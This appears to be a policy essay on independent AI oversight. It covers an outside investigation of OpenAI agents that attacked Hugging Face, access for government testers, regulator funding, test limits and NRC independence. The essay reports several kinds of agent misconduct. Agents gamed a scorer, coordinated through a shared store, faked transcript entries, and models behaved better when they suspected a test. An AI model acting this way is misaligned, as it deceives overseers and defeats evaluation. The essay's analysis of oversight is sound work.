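The fullest outside look at a developer's internal records so far came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave access to two people from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could see and what they concluded.

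They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August. They took no payment. They read about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The agents were supposed to work separately on exercises from ExploitGym, a hacking test. Many had impossible exercises, and while looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined in, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

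According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Better protection for the answers therefore wouldn't have removed the agents' motive, but removing the impossible exercises might have.

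The investigators left many other questions open, mostly because of the terms of their investigation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Those seven did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far its own systems had been compromised, or whether the planned repairs would work. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could resume would have needed answers to most of the omitted questions.

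The team also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes the team found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

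Reading the transcripts would also have taken one person about 65 years of full-time work, if they averaged two million tokens (word fragments) each. The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and judging other agents too charitably. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

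Extra time made a clear difference. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts. The team learned only on its third visit, when it had far more transcripts, that a word it had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the project.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. But they also admit that some of their decisions about wording and redaction were affected by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have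 access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

### Access by permission

OpenAI chose to invite METR, and developers can similarly choose whether to give the US government access. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had reportedly allowed 90 days, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* treats the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

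The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. However, the order gives the testers access before even a limited release, when their findings can still change who receives the model.

British testers need permission from Washington as well as from the developer. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

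On 24 September Reuters, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, because it wanted to secure American systems first (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

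Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official calling this "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so either the policy had exceptions or the Americans had already finished with Astra. The US has a reasonable security argument for going first, since each extra copy of a model that can break into government networks is another that could be stolen. But Washington could use the same argument to delay foreign testers for as long as it still had systems to repair.

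The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the renewed access the next day. Asked how long it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

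### Staff and money

An outside body needs enough money to make use of its access. UK AISI, the best funded of the public testers, has about £66 million a year, or nearly $90 million. According to Transformer, that is almost six times CAISI's funding, and UK AISI has more than three times the staff. CAISI's $15 million is a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

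The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research and on getting companies to adopt AI. The office offered outsiders about €9 million in contracts to help it assess the most serious risks.

In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, which OpenAI provided for free. Paying for them would have taken almost ten days of CAISI's entire budget, and the investigation covered only one incident at one company. A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

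Governments also pay far less than AI developers. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and most American civil servants can't earn much more than $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000, plus shares. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which is enough to fund CAISI for more than six years.

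Some experts take the lower pay anyway. Transformer reports that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in charge, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, Fall was the third head to leave in about a year.

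Officials also told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in early November it still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader. By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A body that doesn't publish may still advise the government well, but outside scientists can't correct its mistakes, and other countries can't use its results.

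### What a test can miss

Even a well-funded body with full access would have to rely on poor tests. Nguyen and colleagues complain that benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Mistakes in a test can hide this saturation. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way. If the true figure is 35%, a score above 65% would be evidence of cheating. A model that scores 65% has solved every solvable target, but a regulator might think it still fails about a third of the time.

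Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 500 test runs. By a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of runs), its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a developer running a million agents a day could face 6,000 incidents daily. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs under conditions that closely resemble real use.

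A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in 2025 by altering models' written reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when the reasoning suggested that someone was testing them, and more often when it suggested that no one was. This evidence gave Apollo good reason for its later caution about its Astra results.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken a good result. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A model that passes then has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 5%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 20% of them, the chance after a pass is 4.5%, and the regulator has learned almost nothing from the result.

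Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested and the way it was used. For instance, whether Astra wrote attack code on request depended mostly on which safeguards were switched on. Further training, new tools or a weaker filter can change a model enough that earlier results no longer apply.

### Ways to learn more

The agents in the Hugging Face attack had read the published paper on ExploitGym and planned their cheating around its description of the scoring, which is another reason to keep tests secret, as Hassabis proposed. But outside scientists can't find broken exercises in a secret test. A control body could keep its questions secret until it replaces them, then publish them.

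Seconding a developer's staff to the control body for a year or two would bring in knowledge that the body can't otherwise afford. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit people for similar "tours of duty", and Christiano's presence there suggests that this can work. However, secondees might go easy on a company they expect to rejoin, so they shouldn't judge its models. A former employer can also become a political liability, as Burns's removal shows. Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

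Continuous presence has a longer record in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. They can walk into the control room unannounced and learn what normal operation looks like. Yet inspectors were based at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Workers discovered the damage in 2002. Evaluators embedded with an AI developer could miss things too, especially if its agents produce more text in a week than the evaluators could read in a lifetime. They might contribute most by knowing which records exist, so that they can ask for the right ones.

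METR proposes that companies log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the investigations. The evidence for involving outsiders is fairly good, since three of them corrected an important part of the account in six days. But under a voluntary scheme, the company chooses which incidents outsiders see.

A legal right of access would take that choice away. The NTSB has such a right and can demand records. It lets the manufacturer's engineers join an investigation because it needs their knowledge, but its own staff write the analysis. A body investigating AI could rely on a developer's researchers in the same way without giving the company a say over what the body publishes.

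MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a statutory right for the UK, because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. They also point out that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government then forbade an American company to hand over its model, the company would probably stay out of the British market for a while rather than defy the order, leaving UK AISI without the model.

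## Whether a separate regulator stays independent and decides in time

A regulator can have full access to a product and still fail, because politicians overrule it or because it decides too late. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates both dangers. Congress created it in 1974 to separate safety decisions from the promotion of nuclear power, and gave its five commissioners fixed terms so that no president could easily replace them. For decades its critics mostly complained that it was slow. In 2025 President Trump tried to speed it up, and in doing so took away much of its independence.

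### Adequate protection

By law, the NRC can license a reactor only if the plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, a phrase Congress never defined. The applicant has to supply the evidence, and the NRC generally presumes that a plant is safe enough if it meets the agency's detailed rules.

In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when requiring anything beyond that. NRC engineers who ask for an extra improvement at an existing plant must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. Adequate protection can still leave some risk. Under goals that the NRC adopted in 1986, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' ordinary risks of dying in an accident or from cancer.

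This doctrine is much more developed than anything an AI regulator could use today, but what it requires still depends on who interprets it. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready. Its staff then drafted a rule that would have made plants protect this equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. In January 2019 the three Republican commissioners removed that requirement over the objections of the other two. The commissioners disagreed about what "adequate" meant, and they couldn't settle the question by reading the statute.

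### The safety record

Two months after the NRC opened in January 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled emergency cooling equipment. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island melted. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had inherited much of its staff from that agency.

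No American power reactor has melted down since then. The plants ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s. The NRC wasn't solely responsible for these improvements, because the industry set up its own inspection body after 1979 and owners learned how expensive a long shutdown was. But strict regulation evidently didn't stop existing plants from producing more power.

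The NRC has also been too lenient at times. In late 2001, before workers found the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, NRC staff suspected that the lid was cracked and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December. The owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC has no duty to promote the nuclear industry, but its inspector general later found that it had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money.

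### The charge of over-caution

Congress will ask nuclear commissioners why they licensed a reactor that melts down, but nobody blames them for the deaths from air pollution when a slow review keeps a utility burning coal for five more years. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants replaced the reactors. Politicians made that decision, but a safety regulator that needlessly refuses a license can do the same kind of harm.

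Trump's order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), accuses the NRC of trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the costs. It also suggests that the NRC profits from delay because it charges applicants by the hour. The second point is weak because Congress sets the NRC's budget and requires the agency to recover nearly all of that money from the industry, so extra hours on one application mostly shift costs from other companies to that applicant.

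In the order, Trump also criticized as unscientific the NRC's assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, in proportion to its size. A National Academies panel judged in 2006 that this assumption fitted the evidence best. At very low doses, though, any effect is too small to measure, so a regulator has to choose which way to err. The NRC chose caution. It tells plants to keep exposure as low as they reasonably can, and its limit for the public is about a third of what the average American receives from natural sources. Plant owners pay for this caution even if the risk turns out to be zero.

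### Why utilities stopped building

According to the order, 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The timing does not fit well with the NRC having caused this decline. Orders fell from about 40 reactors in 1973 to four in 1975, the NRC's first year. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the oil embargo, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974.

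The recent record is better evidence, because it separates the time spent on licensing from the time spent on building:

| Project | NRC review | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | March 2008 to February 2012 | Entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | March 2008 to March 2012 | The owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion |
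| NuScale small reactor (design only) | Early 2017 to January 2023 | The first planned plant was cancelled in 2023 after its expected price rose |
| TerraPower, Wyoming (construction permit only) | March 2024 to early 2026 | Still needs an operating licence |

A small company may not survive a four-year wait. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application, although much of that was engineering it would have needed anyway. But the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and owners have finished only two, both at Vogtle. They abandoned two others during construction and never started the remaining ten. Natural gas had become so cheap by then that utilities with a reactor licence often had no reason to build.

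Regulation can also raise construction costs, especially when new rules force a builder to redo finished work. In a 2020 study of American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues traced more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Slow licensing was therefore a burden, but probably not the main reason Americans stopped building reactors.

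Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the current reforms an experiment to find out whether overregulation was to blame. The experiment will take years to produce a result. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) points out that policies have to last long enough for investors to recover their money. A company that gets a quick licence from one president's NRC still has to sell power for decades under later presidents.

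### How the NRC lost its independence

Trump's first step was an order on 18 February 2025 that put the rules of independent agencies under White House review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must now agree with the White House on significant draft rules before publishing them, and if they can't agree, the president decides.

The May order then required the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months, working with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme. It gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an old one could keep running. It also made facilitating nuclear power part of the NRC's mission. Trump could support this change by citing a bipartisan 2024 law that directed the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

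On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by email. He called his dismissal illegal. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who wanted lighter regulation, left that summer. She cited family reasons, but *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes an earlier White House meeting at which, according to three people, an official made clear that the energy secretary was in charge of the NRC. Two people told Camacho that this made Caputo furious.

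Camacho also found that an Energy Department lawyer sat on the committee steering the NRC's reforms, and that the NRC's new general counsel had come from that department. Three current officials told him that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, so its influence partly reverses the 1974 separation of nuclear regulation from promotion.

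The best-known dispute was over reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already approved for its own use. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that he had objected when the same Energy Department lawyer expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" these designs. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misrepresented a proposal for the agencies to do their reviews at the same time.

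Closer supervision didn't always make the NRC faster. Its commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025. The draft went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

### Faster decisions with fewer people

The NRC (2026) reports that by May 2026 it had issued a construction permit to TerraPower, approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan, and granted 20-year extensions to 18 reactors. It had finished one extension in under 12 months, its fastest ever, and completed a new licensing route for advanced reactors almost two years before Congress's deadline. But TerraPower had applied more than a year before Trump's order, and Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports nuclear power, says the NRC was already getting faster.

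Rewriting the rules has been slower. In March, officials said they would meet the 23 November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May they had finished five of 27 planned rules. The central overhaul, which covers reactor licensing and oversight, was still a proposal when Law360 reported on it in September in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

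In October, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed a rule that lets companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactors. Critics feared this would bypass civilian review, partly because some of the data could be classified. The NRC added a passage confirming that safety standards would stay the same and said it would still do its own review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

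Public hearings on disputed licences often took years. A rule published in November will require them to finish within 18, 12 or six months, depending on how complicated the case is. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that a hearing will start soon after the NRC accepts an objection, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. This saves time without reducing how much anyone examines. After public comments, the NRC also dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations.

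A third change is harder to defend because it would let the NRC's commissioners decide when to hear from the people most likely to disagree with them. The outside experts who warned about the reactor near Detroit in 1956 belonged to what is now the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would end the committee's automatic review of licence extensions and its regular reviews of safety research. The committee would also lose its right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the savings at less than $400,000 a year. The committee's chairman supports the change, and the commissioners could still request particular reviews.

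The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the first year of Trump's term, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. None of this proves that the NRC has approved anything unsafe. *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an article in the National Interest, credits the agency with working to preserve its independence while it speeds up. The reactors it is licensing now won't run for several years, so there is no safety record yet by which to judge its approvals.

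The order enforces the time limits by capping the fees the NRC can charge, so a missed deadline costs the agency money but doesn't give the applicant a licence. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a missed deadline would let the developer release its model. An AI law could use a fee cap instead, as long as the lost fees didn't leave the regulator with even fewer staff.

### The ruling on the president's power to dismiss

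When Trump dismissed Hanson, a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, still protected many members of independent agencies by allowing Congress to require a good reason, such as neglect of duty, for their removal. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had dismissed its two Democratic members because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that anyone who uses it must answer to him. Because the FTC makes binding rules, judges whether companies have broken them and takes companies to court, Roberts concluded that the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. He also argued that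 voters know whom to blame when the president is responsible for every agency.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that government also needs stability and impartial decisions, and that Congress had given these agencies great power on the understanding that they would have some independence. She warned that a president could get round a rule requiring members from both parties by dismissing every member from the other party. She listed the NRC among the agencies that the ruling would probably bring under the president's control.

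The Court left several questions open:

- It treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a special case because of its history. In a separate case the same day, it stopped Trump from removing Governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continues.
- It didn't decide whether Congress can protect judges on specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court.
- It didn't settle the position of lower-ranking officials, whom agency heads appoint.
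- It recognised that some bodies, such as those that only investigate and inform Congress, may not use executive power at all.

An AI regulator that could refuse licences, impose fines and write binding rules would almost certainly fall under the main ruling. It could hardly claim the Federal Reserve's exception, which rests on the precedent of the banks Congress created in 1791 and 1816.

A body that only investigated AI incidents and published its findings might keep some protection, but even that is uncertain, because Sotomayor's list also includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can't punish anyone. Anthropic's draft bill avoids much of the problem by leaving the decision to stop a model to a federal judge, although the president could still dismiss the officials who choose which cases to bring. The ruling doesn't bind Britain or the European Union, and state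 agencies operate under their states' constitutions.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can make a regulator's refusal difficult to reverse even if it can't protect the people who made it from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present for decisions, more than a simple majority to pass them, and Senate approval of appointments.

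Suppose an AI commission has five seats, and releasing a model needs four votes. Two members vote no, and the president dismisses them. The remaining three still can't approve the release, so the president has to nominate replacements and persuade the Senate to confirm at least one. This would take time and attract attention, though a Senate controlled by the president's party might confirm one quickly.

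The same rule would let a president or a hostile Senate block every new model by leaving two seats empty. It would also be dangerous in emergencies, because a few opponents could block an urgent order. Congress could therefore require four votes to approve a dangerous model but only two to pause one briefly. This would make the commission hard to pressure into an approval but easier to pressure into a pause.

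Sunstein, who proposed an AI commission after the ruling, adds that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would hurt the president politically. That might restrain a president who had asked Congress for the commission, but it would do little to restrain a successor who hadn't made the promise.

### Experts with ties to developers

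CAISI had no such protection, because its director works for the Commerce Secretary. Its changes of leadership in 2026 show that any AI regulator would also have difficulty finding experts whom nobody suspects of favouring a company.

When the department replaced Collin Burns in April, it thanked him and said only that it had decided to move in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Kahn also attributes the change to Burns's time at Anthropic, though Burns had worked at OpenAI too.

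His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He had run large scientific programmes and had no obvious tie to a frontier developer, but he hadn't built frontier models. After Fall resigned in July, Arvind Raman, the new head of the national standards institute, also became acting director, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

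A director who used to work at Anthropic might favour the company or be too hard on its competitors. But excluding everyone who has worked for a frontier developer would rule out most of the people who know how these models are trained. The US has been more relaxed about the same problem in nuclear regulation. Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chairman, previously worked for Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant.

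A fixed rule would be fairer than deciding case by case. It could keep officials out of decisions about a former employer for a year or two, alongside limits on the shares they hold and the jobs they take later. A director who couldn't take part in decisions about Anthropic would need a deputy from elsewhere, which is another argument for a commission with several members. The rule would have to treat every developer alike. Otherwise a president could call ties to a disliked company a conflict of interest while treating ties to a favoured one as useful experience.

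### When a review is worth the delay

Even an honest and expert reviewer can cost more than it saves. A simple sum shows what this depends on. A review pays if

p × c × s × H > d × V

Here p is the chance that a model has a grave flaw, and c is the chance that the reviewer catches a flaw that nobody else would have caught in time. H is the harm the flaw would cause, and s is the share of that harm that other models wouldn't cause anyway. The delay lasts d months, and V is the benefit society loses in each month.

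The figures here are all illustrative. If p = 1%, c = 50%, s = 1 and H = $500 billion, the review is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. Suppose each month of delay costs $1 billion, which should be less than the developer's lost sales because most customers can keep using an older model. A one-month review would then be worth much more than it costs, and a review of two and a half months would break even.

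| c | s | Value of the review | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $2.5 billion | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 1 | $1 billion | 1 month |
| 50% | 0.4 | $1 billion | 1 month |
| 50% | 0.2 | $0.5 billion | About 2 weeks |
| 10% | 0.2 | $0.1 billion | About 3 days |

A one-month review breaks even when c × s equals 20%. A developer that already tests its models well lowers c, because fewer flaws remain for the reviewer to find. Competitors lower s, because their models can cause the same harm. If an open-weight model catches up after five months, and the harm would otherwise have been spread evenly over two years, s is only about 0.2. The review then loses money, unless the reviewer is looking for a harm that a competitor's model wouldn't cause instead, such as an escape during testing.

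An 18-month review, the NRC's new limit for reactors, would cost $18 billion in delay. With p at 1% and H at $500 billion, no review could be worth more than $5 billion, even if the reviewer caught every flaw. With p still at 1%, c at 50% and s at 1, H would have to exceed $3.6 trillion to justify the delay. A frontier model can be out of date before an 18-month review ends, whereas a reactor may run for 60 years and loses only a small part of its useful life to a late licence.

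However, only the delay that the review adds to the release counts towards d. If reviewers start work during training and run their tests alongside the developer's, a six-month review might postpone the release by two weeks. Delays from mistaken refusals also count. If the reviewer wrongly holds back one safe model in 20 for six months, that adds 0.3 months to the average delay, or $0.3 billion per model.

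A deadline can make the result worse if reviewers become less careful in order to meet it. Suppose a regulator saves $1 billion by cutting its review from two months to one. If its hurried staff then catch only 20% of the flaws that others miss, down from 50%, the value of the review falls from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, a loss of $1.5 billion that outweighs the saving.

Political pressure works in the same way, because finding a flaw prevents no harm unless the regulator acts on it. If the reviewers gave in to the White House in half of the cases where they found a grave flaw, c would effectively fall from 50% to 25%. The review would then be worth $1.25 billion, slightly less than the $1.3 billion cost of a one-month delay, which includes $0.3 billion for mistaken refusals.
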